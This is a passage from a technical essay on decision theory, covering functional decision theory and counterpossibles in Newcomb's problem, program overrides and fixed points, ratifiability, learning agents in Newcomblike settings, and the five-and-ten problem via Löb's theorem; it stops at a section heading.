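The variable N is part of Fiona's model, but its name refers to P and G, which make up that model. Yudkowsky and Soares call this self-reference "harmless". Fiona needs a name for the output of her decision function, and she can have one without knowing the output. Kleene's recursion theorem, which guarantees that programs can use their own text, shows how to build a model that contains an accurate description of itself. Yudkowsky and Soares also warn against confusing the variable N, which Fiona manipulates while deliberating, with the action her deliberation produces.

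The claim is correct about the name. Without running anything, a program can rebuild its own text, store it, and attach a blank entry labelled "output of this text". But Fiona also has to give N a place in the graph and a probability.

Fiona can understand the argument for taking one box, and she knows that she follows functional decision theory, so Yudkowsky and Soares give N = "one box" a probability close to 1. She is then about 99% sure that box B is full. A common objection is that she should now take both boxes. They reply that Fiona evaluates taking both boxes by imagining that her decision function returned "both boxes", in which case the predictor would probably have left box B empty. They compare this with asking what properties elliptic curves would have if Fermat's last theorem were false. Because Fiona sets N instead of conditioning on it, she would not divide by zero even if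 she were certain that N is "one box".

When the predictor runs the agent's own code, one can confirm this reply without any theory of decisions. The following agent changes its mind after seeing where its reasoning leads:

```
def second_thoughts():
    if all_calls() == "one box":
        return "both boxes"
    return "one box"
```

The predictor also runs `second_thoughts`, so both calls return "both boxes" and the agent receives 1,000. Any further reflection by the agent is part of its program, so the predictor's copy does it too.

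Placing N in the graph is harder. In Fiona's graph for Newcomb's problem, no arrows lead into N, but a real decision function has steps that lead to its output. The program `all_calls` fills in the table `values`, finds the higher entry, and returns the matching action. In a graph with these steps, an override on the output removes the arrow from the comparison to the output and leaves the earlier steps unchanged. After the agent imposes "both boxes", the model contains a table in which taking one box has the higher value, but the output is "both boxes".

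This causes no error if the world uses only the output, as the prediction world does. But a predictor could instead stop A just before it returns, read the table, and predict the action with the higher entry. She would be exactly as reliable as a predictor who runs A to the end. If the table stays fixed when the agent imposes "both boxes", she still predicts "one box", so the agent calculates 1,001,000 for both boxes, the same false forecast that the single-call override produces.

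Yudkowsky and Soares's notion of subjunctive dependence covers this case, because the predictor who reads the table computes the same function as A. The graph should therefore have an arrow from N to her prediction. With that arrow the payoffs are right, but the model still contains a contradiction, because the predictor reads a table that favours one box and writes down "both boxes".

One could also place the override earlier. Kocurek represents a decision algorithm as a function that takes a situation and an option and returns the option's expected value. The table entries are then outputs of the function, so supposing different outputs changes the table along with the choice. But the calculation that produced the entries comes before the override and still leads to the original numbers. Wherever the override goes, some of the agent's reasoning before it does not lead to the imposed result.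 The graph has to specify which parts of that reasoning change with the output, and the self-reference in the name of N does not help with this.

### Supposing that the function returned something else

Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argue in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* that decision theory needs counterpossibles, meaning impossible suppositions, such as that A returned "both boxes" when its code returns "one box". The philosopher Will MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, identifies these suppositions as the only difference between functional and causal decision theory. Apart from the effects of its actions, a functional agent considers a correlation only if it would differ in the impossible worlds where its algorithm had another output. An objection to impossible suppositions therefore affects every case in which the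 two theories disagree.

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his objections. He says he knows of no good model for supposing something impossible. When mathematicians reason from a false assumption in order to refute it, such as that there is a largest prime number, they accept every consequence, including contradictions. By that standard, if functional decision theory recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty and would also contain a million and a round square.

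Overriding every call to A avoids this result because it deletes the definition of A. A contradiction follows only if the false output is combined with that definition, from which one can derive the true output. If a programmer replaces `6288 + 1048` in a program with 3159, the program still runs and produces a definite, though possibly useless, result. Similarly, the prediction world with both calls to A replaced by "both boxes" is an ordinary program that returns 1,000, so the agent has calculated a true fact about an edited program.

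Schwarz's objection then becomes whether this fact answers the question the agent was asking. If the predictor runs A's own code, it is at least a natural answer. But the predictor might use a different program, B, which usually agrees with A but works in another way. Some critics hold that nothing settles whether B would have returned "both boxes" if A had. The code of A and B determines what each program returns, but not what B would return if A returned something that A cannot return. On this view, functional decision theory makes no recommendation in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor's simulation is exact. Soares and Levinstein acknowledge the gap. They say that the outputs of an agent and a decent but imperfect approximation of her should still vary together, and that this requires an account of when two algorithms are similar.

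A more modest method is to estimate how likely it is that the predictor's program computes the same function as the agent's. Let r be that probability. With probability r, the prediction follows the imposed action, as under an all-calls override. Otherwise it stays fixed, as under a single-call override, and box B is full with probability p. One box is then worth

r × 1,000,000 + (1 − r) × p × 1,000,000,

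and both boxes are worth

1,000 + (1 − r) × p × 1,000,000.

The difference is r × 1,000,000 − 1,000, so the agent should take one box if r is above 0.001, whatever p is. The agent now has to settle whether two programs compute the same function, which programmers can often do by reading and testing the code, instead of settling what B would do in an impossible world.

This method still requires the agent to distinguish sharing a function from agreeing by chance. Suppose B is the single line `return "one box"`. If A also returns "one box", the two agree, but B would return the same thing whatever program the agent ran. An agent that concluded from this agreement that A and B share a function would take one box and receive 1,000,000, when it could have had 1,001,000 by taking both. A single output from B looks the same as a perfect copy's, so the agent has to know something about how B works.

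Schwarz also objects that supposing something impossible makes an agent's probabilities incoherent. An agent who supposes that a mathematical function has a different value presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. She is then certain of both the axioms and something they rule out, which ordinary probability theory does not allow. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce also covers functional decision theory. Joyce proved that an agent whose preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions will maximise expected utility, but according to Schwarz, his theorem assumes that supposing something leaves an agent's probabilities coherent.

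Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. They write that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. They also cite research, going back to 1983, on assigning probabilities to unsettled logical statements. A functional agent does not need a complete theory of impossible suppositions, since it only has to work out how predictions of its action would change with its output.

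The twin primes example fits an agent that is still deliberating and doesn't yet know its output. It fits Fiona less well, since she is nearly certain that she will take one box and still has to evaluate taking both. Research on logical uncertainty mostly concerns not knowing whether a statement is true, which is different from supposing that a known truth is false. The comparison with Fermat's last theorem would be closer, because mathematicians have proved that theorem. But Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for working out which properties of elliptic curves would change if it were false.

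Suppose that functional decision theory in fact recommends B for problem P and B′ for problem P′. Schwarz also asks whether an agent who supposes that it recommended A for P may assume that it would still recommend B′ for P′. If not, the theory will sometimes recommend an act because of the advantages of a different act in a different problem. A programmer has to choose whether to override one output or the whole policy. Overriding A("full") leaves A("empty") to its own code, while overriding the policy sets both. Neither override by itself determines the outputs for problems that the world program does not mention.

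An override on the type can also set the choices of people whom the agent cannot affect. In an example by Schwarz, a man is deciding whether to have a child. He is sure that a child would make his life miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, so it recommends having a child. Schwarz concludes that functional agents have much worse lives in this case than causal agents. His comparison changes only the son's decision theory, not the father's. If both had followed causal decision theory, the father would have had no children and the son would not exist. But a son whose father followed functional decision theory does live better if he follows causal decision theory himself.

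Schwarz suggests that the agent could suppose she is the kind of person who takes one box in this situation. Such people are possible, and he sees no reason why it should matter if they do not follow functional decision theory. In the prediction world, this amounts to replacing A with another program in both calls, and it gives 1,000,000 and 1,000, as the all-calls override does. The results may differ when a call belongs to someone else. If the son supposes that he is the kind of person who has no children, this implies nothing about his father, and a prisoner's supposition about herself seems to imply nothing about her twin.

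In MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), Soares conceded that no one yet knew how to respect logical dependence in general, but said that people did know how in many simple cases. The prediction world is one of these simple cases, because every place where the agent's output matters is a visible call to A. The dependence is just as clear in the father and son example, yet the two overrides give different advice there. A better theory of impossible suppositions would not settle which advice the son should follow.

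## When the imposed output and the inner run agree

In the prediction world, an agent that overrides a single call forecasts its payoff correctly from depth 2 on, because from that depth the inner run returns "both boxes" and so does the agent. Whether the two can agree depends on the world's payoffs. For a world program with one call for the prediction and one for the act, one can check by listing how the single-call override responds to each possible result of the inner run:

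```
def recommend(world, prediction):
    values = {}
    for action in [5, 10]:
        values[action] = world(prediction, action)
    return max(values, key=values.get)
```

Here `world` is a payoff rule, such as the last line of the matching world written as a function of `prediction` and `act`. The function `recommend` takes the output of the inner run and returns the action the agent then chooses. An output is a fixed point if `recommend` returns it unchanged.

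With two actions, only four such maps are possible: always return 5, always return 10, return the same number, or return the other number. In the prediction world, taking both boxes is the best reply to either prediction, so the map always returns "both boxes", which is its only fixed point. In the matching world, the best reply to 5 is 5 and to 10 is 10, so both are fixed points. In the mismatch world, the best reply is always the other number, so there is no fixed point.

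An agent with a depth limit starts from its default and applies `recommend` once per level. The output at each depth depends only on the output one level further in, so an agent with k actions must repeat an earlier output within k levels. From then on its outputs cycle, and the cycle has length one if they reach a fixed point.

### Defaults that confirm themselves

Suppose the programmer of an agent in the matching world sets the default to 5. At depth 1 the inner run returns 5. In the model, taking 5 then yields 5, and taking 10 yields 0 because it does not match the prediction, so the agent returns 5. At depth 2 the inner run is the depth-1 agent, which returns 5, so the calculation is the same. At depth 2,000 the agent still values 10 at 0, returns 5, and receives the 5 it forecast. If the programmer had set the default to 10, the agent would return 10 and value 5 at 0 at every depth.

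The default exists only to end the regress, and a programmer might choose it without looking at the payoffs. Here it determines the output, because `recommend` returns whatever it is given. Even if the 10 were worth ten million, an agent with a default of 5 would still calculate a payoff of 0 for it. All two thousand nested evaluations agree only because each one repeats the default assumed at the bottom.

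In the mismatch world, the output flips at each level. With a default of 5, the agent returns 10 at depth 1, 5 at depth 2, and 10 at depth 3. At every depth it expects to receive 10, because in its model the act differs from the inner run's output. In the real world program, both calls run the whole agent, so they return the same number and the agent receives 0. The forecast would be right if the real predictor ran the agent with one level fewer, but the two calls would then run different programs.

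An all-calls override uses no inner run and therefore no default:

| World | Override | Default | Output at depths 1, 2, 3 | Forecast | Payoff received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Single-call | 5 | 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Matching | Single-call | 10 | 10, 10, 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Matching | All-calls | none | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Mismatch | Single-call | 5 | 10, 5, 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Mismatch | Single-call | 10 | 5, 10, 5 | 10 | 0 |
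| Mismatch | All-calls | none | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the mismatch world, the all-calls agent finds that both actions are worth 0, and it returns 5 only because the code checks 5 first. It earns no more than the single-call agent, since no program can earn anything there. But it correctly forecasts 0, which matters once there is another option. If an agent were offered a payment of 1 not to play, it should accept, but an agent that expects 10 would refuse.

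With three or more actions, a world can have a fixed point that the nested runs never reach. Suppose the mismatch world also has the action "pass", which yields 1 if the predictor foresaw it and 0 otherwise, and that 5 and 10 yield 0 when the prediction is "pass". The best reply to "pass" is then "pass", so it is a fixed point. But an agent whose default is 5 or 10 still alternates between 5 and 10 from one depth to the next and receives 0, while an all-calls agent passes and receives 1.

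### Overrides and Rogers's theorem

An override is a computable transformation of programs, and by Rogers's theorem every such transformation leaves at least one program computing the same function as before. The override that replaces any program with one that immediately returns 5 preserves the behaviour of exactly those programs that always return 5. Imposing 5 on an agent that would return 5 anyway therefore doesn't change its behaviour, but imposing 10 does. A deterministic agent can evaluate only one of its actions without contradicting its own code, and that is the one it will take.

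The override that works like a hardware fault, which runs the program first and then overwrites the result with 5, has more fixed points than an override that replaces the program outright. A program that runs forever is a fixed point only of the first, because the run never reaches the overwriting step.

Single-call deliberation is also a transformation of programs. It takes a program e and gives a program that runs e, applies `recommend` to the result, and returns the output. An agent that deliberates by running itself without a depth limit is a fixed point of this transformation, since it runs its own text and applies `recommend` to the result. By Rogers's theorem, such a program exists for every world.

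In the mismatch world, the transformation runs the program and returns the other action. Rogers's theorem still guarantees a fixed point, but every fixed point runs forever, for the same reason that the earlier program `contrary` does.

In the matching world, the transformation runs the program and returns its result unchanged. Every program is then a fixed point, whether it returns 5, returns 10 or runs forever, so the theorem does not constrain what the agent does. An agent that runs itself and waits for the answer runs forever. To return a number, it needs extra code, such as the default at the depth limit. Rogers's example of a transformation that alters no program's behaviour yet yields a program that always outputs 0 also depends on a special case in the code.

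### Answers that need no inner run

Kleene's first recursion theorem, which yields only the outputs that a definition forces, also applies to a deliberating agent. Let "nothing" stand for an inner run that has not returned, and let F be the map from what the agent has learned about the inner run to what it can conclude about its own output. F must be monotone, meaning that the agent never withdraws a conclusion when it learns more. So if F gives an answer from "nothing", it must give the same answer whether the inner run returns 5 or 10. Starting from "nothing" and applying F until the result stops changing gives the least fixed point.

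If the agent always waits for the inner run, then F gives "nothing" for "nothing", and the least fixed point is an agent that never answers. An agent that reads the payoff rule can sometimes do better, because it can compare its actions under every possible prediction before it starts an inner run. In the prediction world, taking both boxes wins under either prediction, so a single-call agent can return that answer while the predictor's copy has not even started:

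| World | F from "nothing" | F from the first action | F from the second action | Least fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction (one box, both boxes) | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes | both boxes |
| Matching (5, 10) | nothing | 5 | 10 | nothing |
| Mismatch (5, 10) | nothing | 10 | 5 | nothing |

Comparing the actions under every prediction is quick when there are two predictions and the payoff rule is one line long. In a larger world the comparison might never finish, and the agent cannot know in advance whether to wait for it or for the inner run. It can instead run one step of each in turn and return the first answer. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* gives an example in which this alternation is essential. A program should output 0 on input x if a function f has the value 0 at 2x or at 2x + 1. If the program tries to compute one of these values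 before starting on the other, it can get stuck because f is undefined there, even though the other value is 0. A program that alternates between the two computations finds the 0.

The recursion theorem alone may produce a fixed point that is not the least one. The same thesis explains how Rogers repaired this for transformations that depend only on what a program computes, not on its text. The repaired transformation goes through every finite piece of behaviour that a program might show, here "nothing", "returns 5" and "returns 10". For each piece, it works out the original transformation's answer but uses it only after checking that the program behaves that way. In the prediction world, an agent built like this gets "both boxes" from "nothing", which needs no check. In the matching world, "returns 5" would give the answer 5, but the agent may use it only after its own run has returned 5,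 so it never answers.

A depth limit performs the same iteration but starts from the default, which is an unsupported claim about the agent. The outputs can therefore settle on an arbitrary number or alternate forever. Starting from "nothing" removes the arbitrariness but does not change the override. In the prediction world, the least fixed point is to take both boxes, and the agent still receives 1,000.

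### Ratifiable acts

Philosophers arrived at the same fixed points without using programs. Richard Jeffrey's theory is the standard form of evidential decision theory, and in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983) he required a rational decision to be ratifiable. Roughly, an act is ratifiable if it still looks best to the agent once she is sure she will take it. Jeffrey wanted his theory to agree with causal decision theory about Newcomb's problem without using causal notions.

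Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, made the idea exact. Let the states K be the facts that the agent's act cannot influence, such as what the predictor wrote down. The value of act B on the assumption that the agent is going to take act A is

U(B | A) = the sum over all states K of P(K | A) × V(B and K),

where V is the payoff. The agent uses A as evidence about the state and then asks what B would earn in that state. Act A is ratifiable if U(A | A) is at least as high as U(B | A) for every alternative B.

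If the predictor runs the agent's code, assuming A makes it certain that the prediction is A, so U(B | A) is the payoff for prediction A and act B. `recommend` compares these payoffs when the inner run returns A. For an exact predictor, the ratifiable acts are therefore the fixed points of the single-call override. The definition also covers predictors who make mistakes. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. An agent who is sure she will take both boxes values taking both at 11,000 and taking one at 10,000. If she is sure she will take one box, she values taking one at 990,000 and taking both at 991,000. Taking both boxes has the higher value in each case, so it is the only ratifiable act.

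The matching world appears in Skyrms's paper as the Nice Demon, who predicts which of two acts the agent will choose. If he is right, she gets 1 for the first act or 2 for the second. Both acts are ratifiable. In Skyrms's example, the agent initially thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the demon predicted the first act. A causal calculation values the first act at 0.9 and the second at 0.2, so her initial opinion leads her to the smaller prize, just as the default of 5 does for the program. The mismatch world corresponds to the Mean Demon, where the agent loses 50 or 100 if the demon predicts her correctly and nothing if he is wrong, and neither act is ratifiable.

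Skyrms also proves a result about an agent who is about to receive some information. If she knows that she will then choose the act with the highest causal expected utility, and already knows which act she would choose for each thing she might learn, she must be certain from the start that she will choose a ratifiable act. The Mean Demon has no ratifiable act, so no agent facing it can know this much about herself. A simpler version holds for programs. If a single-call agent's inner run returns the agent's own output, that output is a fixed point. The mismatch world has no fixed point, so no inner run there can return the agent's own output.

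The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes what an agent should do when no act is ratifiable, or when several are, as an open problem. One proposal it reports is to compare degrees of ratifiability, which J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett introduced separately. With two options, A and B, the degree of A is U(A | A) − U(B | A), and the agent should prefer the option with the higher degree. In the matching world, 10 has degree 10 and 5 has degree 5, so the agent takes 10. In the prediction world, taking both boxes has degree 1,000 and taking one has degree −1,000. In the mismatch world, both numbers have degree −10, so the rule does not choose between them.

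When the predictor is exact, this rule combines the two kinds of override. U(A | A) is the value that an all-calls override gives to A, and U(B | A) is the value that a single-call override gives to B when the inner run returns A. The agent can calculate both without running itself, so the rule needs no default. But the rule does not always find the better fixed point. If taking 5 after a prediction of 10 paid 9 instead of 0 in the matching world, both numbers would still be fixed points, but 10 would have a degree of only 1, while 5 would still have a degree of 5. The agent would take 5 and receive 5, when it could have received 10. According to the encyclopedia, Jack Spencer has similarly objected that the proposal sometimes forbids an option with better prospects than all the others.

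### Learning by trial

So far the agents have calculated the value of each action. An agent could instead learn the values from experience, but Bell, Linsefors and colleagues proved in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that, for a large class of learners, experience does not correct a bad assumption the learner makes about itself.

In this setting, an agent repeatedly chooses actions at random according to its policy, a list of probabilities for its actions. The reward depends on both the action and the policy, as if a predictor knew the probabilities but not the particular draw. The agent is value-based, meaning it keeps an estimate of the reward for each action, called a Q-value. It usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but occasionally explores by trying another.

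The theorem shows that if an agent meets two conditions and its policy converges, the limiting policy is ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent still takes is among the best given that policy. First, in the long run, the agent must almost always choose an action whose Q-value is highest or nearly so. Second, if its policy converges, its Q-values must approach the true expected rewards under that policy. Bell and colleagues show that the second condition holds for agents that store one Q-value per situation and action and use any of three standard learning rules. These agents must also explore infinitely often and adjust their learning rates suitably, and the rewards must change continuously with the policy.

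In their version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes always pays 5 more than taking one if the prediction is held fixed. But an agent that always takes one box earns 10, while an agent that always takes both earns 5. Suppose that a learner has almost settled on one box. Whenever it explores and takes both, it receives 15, because the predictor expected one box. The Q-value for taking both therefore rises above the Q-value for taking one, and the agent begins to take both more often. The predictor adapts and usually leaves box B empty, so the reward falls towards 5. If the agent settles on any policy, it settles on taking both boxes. Each exploratory choice works like a single-call override, since it changes one act while the prediction still follows the agent's usual behaviour, so the learner estimates by experiment the same values that the single-call agent computes.

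This result does not apply to an agent that stops exploring, which can settle on taking one box because it no longer finds out what the alternative pays. For such agents, Bell and colleagues prove the weaker theorem that all the actions they keep taking must be equally good given the policy. This is trivially true if an agent keeps taking only one action.

The theorem limits where a learner can converge but does not guarantee that it converges. Bell and colleagues formalise Death in Damascus as a choice between two cities, with a reward of 10 for being where Death did not expect, as in the mismatch world. If policies may be random, a ratifiable one always exists when rewards vary continuously with the policy, and here it is to choose each city half of the time. A learner that always favours one action and explores with a shrinking probability can never settle on equal chances, so it never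 settles. They also construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is an even mixture, and a class of learners almost surely fails to converge to it. Near the even mixture, learning pushes the agent away, so the process does not lead to this fixed point, as with "pass" in the extended mismatch world.

Other theorems in the paper concern how often a learner takes each action when its policy keeps changing. If the policy at each step gets closer to picking a single action, then any actions that keep a positive share of the steps in the long run must be equally good for an agent that always takes them. In the mismatch world, always taking 5 and always taking 10 both yield 0, so a learner can keep alternating between them. In the matching world they yield 5 and 10, so if the proportions settle at all, the learner must end up taking one of them almost always.

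Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners that assign values to whole policies, instead of to actions, converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility, which in Newcomb's problem means taking one box. Trying out a policy changes both the act and what the predictor expects, as an all-calls override does. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) take the theorem as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. Their agent keeps a set of hypotheses about the world and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across them. They report that it finds the optimal strategy in Newcomb's problem. The implementation is a proof of concept for single-situation problems with finitely many outcomes.

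### Whether the 0 is a mistake

In the matching world, the agent with a default of 5 assigns a value of 0 to taking 10. This is correct as a statement about the payoff table, where the entry for prediction 5 and act 10 is 0. If a cosmic ray changed the act to 10 after the prediction, the agent would get nothing. A learner that nearly always takes 5 and occasionally tries 10 would also find that 10 yields almost nothing. Bell and colleagues' theorem assumes accurate Q-values, but in their coordination game, where matching yields 2 or 1 depending on the action, always taking the worse action is ratifiable. A learner could therefore have accurate Q-values and still get half of what it could have had.

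But no program A can produce that entry of the table, since both calls run A. A program that returned 10 would receive 10. The 0 is the correct value of a state that the agent cannot bring about, so it is a mistake to compare it with the 5 that the agent can get by taking 5. The agent wanted to know which output to have, but the 0 is only what it would earn if something broke.

Skyrms's Nice Demon shows how far the possible answers differ. While the agent is undecided, the evidential value of the second act is 2, because she is certain that the demon predicts correctly. Once she is sure that she will take the first act, the causal value of the second is 0. Its evidential value is then undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. An all-calls override still gives 2, because it doesn't depend on how likely the agent is to take the act.

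A causal decision theorist can defend the calculated payoff of 0 for taking 10. If the prediction is already 5, an agent who takes 10 gets nothing, so it should take 5, just as a driver should keep left where everyone else does. This is a good defence when the prediction has a separate source, such as a one-line program that always returns 5. The agent would calculate the same 0 there and should take 5. As with the one-line predictor in Newcomb's problem, the agent has to know whether the code that produced the prediction is its own.

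When the imposed output and the inner run agree, the defence justifies the choice given the belief but does not justify the belief. The driver knows what other drivers do because she has watched them, whereas the agent concludes that it will take 5 because its programmer typed a 5 at the bottom of the recursion. Causal decision theorists would also rather end up at 10 in the matching world, and taking 10 is ratifiable, so you can regard the result as a failure without taking a side on Newcomb's problem.

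The 10 that the agent expects in the mismatch world, like the 0 it expects in the matching world, is the correct payoff for a pair of outputs that no single program can produce. The agent in the mismatch world expects the 10 from the action it takes, so the actual payoff of 0 immediately contradicts that expectation. But in the matching world the 0 is for the action the agent rejects, so no payoff ever contradicts it. The same is true of the 0 for one box in the prediction world.

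## The five-and-ten problem as an override inside a proof

An agent program that proves theorems about its own code, instead of running it, needs no inner runs and no default action at the bottom of them. A proof that returning 10 leads to a payoff of 10 may be only a few lines long, even if the agent itself runs for years. But proofs bring a fault of their own. Demski and Garrabrant demonstrate it with an agent that chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. In the style of the earlier programs, their universe and agent look like this:

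```
def U():
    act = A()
    if act == 10:
        return 10
    if act == 5:
        return 5

def A():
    for proof in proofs_up_to(N):
        for x in [0, 5, 10]:
            for y in [0, 5, 10]:
                if x > y and proves(proof, S(x, y)):
                    return 5
    return 10
```

Here S(x, y) is the sentence "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y". The function `proofs_up_to(N)` lists every proof of at most N characters, and `proves` checks whether a proof establishes a given sentence. A and U have access to each other's code by quining. U pays what A returns, and there is no predictor.

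A takes 5 only if it finds a valid proof that 5 pays more than 10. When N is small, the search fails and A returns 10, but once N is large enough, A always returns 5, even though 10 pays more.

Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, calls agents of this type meliorizers. They have a fallback action and abandon it only for one that provably yields more. Slepnev's original agent(), which has no fallback and takes the action with the highest payoff it has proved, is vulnerable in the same way.

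### Provability and Löb's theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving new sentences from them. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier sentences by a rule, so a program can check it. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, a set of axioms about the natural numbers. Because one can encode programs, their runs and proofs as numbers, Peano Arithmetic can describe the behaviour of any program and express the sentence "P has a proof in this system", written □P.

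A system is sound if everything it proves is true. If we trust a system, we will accept □P → P ("if P is provable, then P is true") for every sentence P. One might expect the system to prove all these sentences too. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that it does so only in trivial cases:

If the system proves □P → P, then it proves P.

Critch (2016) illustrates this in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. Suppose the hypothesis is false. It still seems safe to claim that if the hypothesis is provable, it is true. But if the system could prove this claim, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove the hypothesis, which is false.

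Löb was answering Leon Henkin's question about sentences that assert their own provability. Let H be the sentence "H is provable". Then □H → H holds by the definition of H, so by Löb's theorem the system proves H, and H is true. A program that runs itself and returns the result never returns anything, but a sentence about its own proof can have a definite answer, which is why the proof-searching agent reaches a decision.

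The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians construct in much the same way as a quine. Call it ψ, and let it state "if ψ is provable, then P". Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists what else the proof needs. If the system proves X, it must also prove □X. It must be able to combine proofs, so that □(X → Y) and □X together give □Y. It must also prove □X → □□X for every X. The system can then prove each of the following lines, given that it proves □P → P:

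1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → P), by the construction of ψ.
2. □ψ → □(□ψ → P), because a proof of ψ leads to a proof of the equivalent sentence.
3. □ψ → (□□ψ → □P), by combining proofs.
4. □ψ → □□ψ.
5. □ψ → □P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. □ψ → P, from line 5 and □P → P.
7. ψ, from lines 1 and 6.
8. □ψ, because the system has just proved ψ.
9. P, from lines 6 and 8.

The proof uses the assumption about P only at line 6. According to an article in *Inference*, the proof has the same structure as Curry's paradox, which uses "true" in place of "provable". A sentence is true exactly when what it states is the case, so Curry's version needs no assumption like □P → P, and one can apparently prove any sentence, including false ones. Löb's theorem is not a paradox, because the system does not prove □P → P for every P.

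The five-and-ten argument needs □P → P for only one sentence P, and A's code guarantees that this sentence is true if it is provable. An agent that relied on □P → P for every P would be inconsistent, because a consistent system cannot prove its own soundness.

### Deriving the 5

Let P be the sentence S(5, 0), "if A() = 5 then U() = 5, and if A() = 10 then U() = 0". Again, the system can prove each line:

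1. If A() = 5, then U() = 5. This follows from U's code.
2. If A() = 5, then the sentence "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is true, because A() = 10 is false.
3. If A() = 5, then P, from lines 1 and 2.
4. □P → A() = 5. If P has a proof, A's search finds it, and since 5 is greater than 0, A returns 5.
5. □P → P, from lines 3 and 4.
6. P, from line 5 by Löb's theorem.

Since the system proves P, A finds a proof of P and returns 5.

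Line 2 depends on what "if" means in logic. "If X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, so it is true whenever X is false, and logicians then call it vacuously true. Since A returns 5, the statement "if A returns 10, then U pays 0" is vacuously true, and it would still be true with 10 or a million in place of 0.

P is true, and A's proof of it is valid. Demski and Garrabrant call the proof spurious, since the claim about 10 holds only because the agent does not take 10.

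One can also see the circularity by listing which of the nine sentences S(x, y) would be true for each output:

| A returns | True sentences |
|---|---|
| 5 | S(5, 0), S(5, 5), S(5, 10) |
| 10 | S(0, 10), S(5, 10), S(10, 10) |

S(5, 10) describes the payoffs as we would, and it is true in both cases. The only sentence in the table with x greater than y is S(5, 0), which is true exactly when A returns 5. So when A looks for a proof that 5 is better, it is looking for a proof that it will take 5. The LessWrong post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* illustrates this with an agent that drinks coffee unless it can prove that it will do something fatal instead. By Löb's theorem the agent does the fatal thing, even though a proof that it will do so isn't a reason to do it.

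In the comments on abramdemski and Garrabrant's *Decision Theory* (2018), an earlier online version of this material, a reader objected that the agent makes no error by failing to choose the action that pays most, because its code never computes which action that is. abramdemski replied that one should judge a design by how well it does, and that someone unfamiliar with spurious proofs could easily write such an agent by accident. Researchers had seriously proposed something similar. The reply is convincing because the condition in A's code looks like a sensible safeguard against taking 5 for no reason.

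### The supposition and the code

To prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 0", one adds A() = 10 as a temporary premise and derives U() = 0. This premise acts as a single-call override because it sets the output of A without changing A's code. The definition of A is still among the axioms, so the system can also derive A() = 5, which gives A two outputs, 10 and 5.

A simulator that contains such a contradiction still returns one definite number, because an interpreter executes each instruction without checking whether two values agree. In a proof, however, a contradiction implies every sentence, so the premise A() = 10 leads to U() = 0, but also to U() = 10 and any other payoff. The agent acts on U() = 0 because that is the conclusion its code searches for.

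Both kinds of agent suppose one output while the code for another stays in place, and neither learns what a program that returned 10 would receive. In both cases the false evaluation is of the action the agent rejects, so, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, the agent may never get the feedback that would correct it. Thinking longer does not help either, because the agent's conclusion is already valid.

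The five-and-ten problem only partly resembles the matching world, where the default selects the outcome and an agent with a default of 5 takes 5 at every depth. Here the fallback is already 10, but A's code takes 5 if it finds a certain proof, and Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists. The 0 in the matching world is also an entry in the payoff table, whereas U has no line that returns 0. The 0 in the five-and-ten problem comes from the list of values that the programmer allowed for y. If the list had included −1,000, the agent could have proved that payoff by the same argument.

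A simulating agent would take 10 in U. There is no predictor, so a single-call override gives 5 for taking 5 and 10 for taking 10 without any inner run. Extra computation changes nothing in the matching world, but in the five-and-ten problem an agent with a short proof search takes 10, and a longer search makes it take 5.

A vacuous claim does no harm if it concerns an action that is in fact worse. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a person who knows that she will take the $10 and asks what would happen if she took the $5. She may reach an absurd answer, such as that she would have to be blind, but this does no harm because she still takes the $10. A formal agent can be in the same position with the bills swapped, so that it takes the $5 and reaches an absurd answer about taking the $10.

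Fallenstein explains which agents are exposed to this. In a system proposed by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, the agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves a goal. If the goal is a payoff of at least 7, the agent would need to prove "if A() = 5 then U() ≥ 7" before taking 5. Taking 5 would then make this sentence false, because the payoff would be 5. A sound system therefore never leads the agent to take 5. The agent relies only on the claim about the action it takes, and that claim cannot be vacuously true because its "if" part is true.

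This protection lasts only while the agent does not compare actions. The problem can persist in realistic agents, even though, as Fallenstein notes, they usually can't find the best action, let alone prove that it is best. Such an agent may well keep a fallback and look for something provably better, and comparing the two exposes it to spurious proofs again. An agent with a fixed goal avoids the comparison, but it may settle for less than the best payoff. If its goal were a payoff of at least 3, it could take the $5 with a sound proof.

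### A supplier of valid proofs

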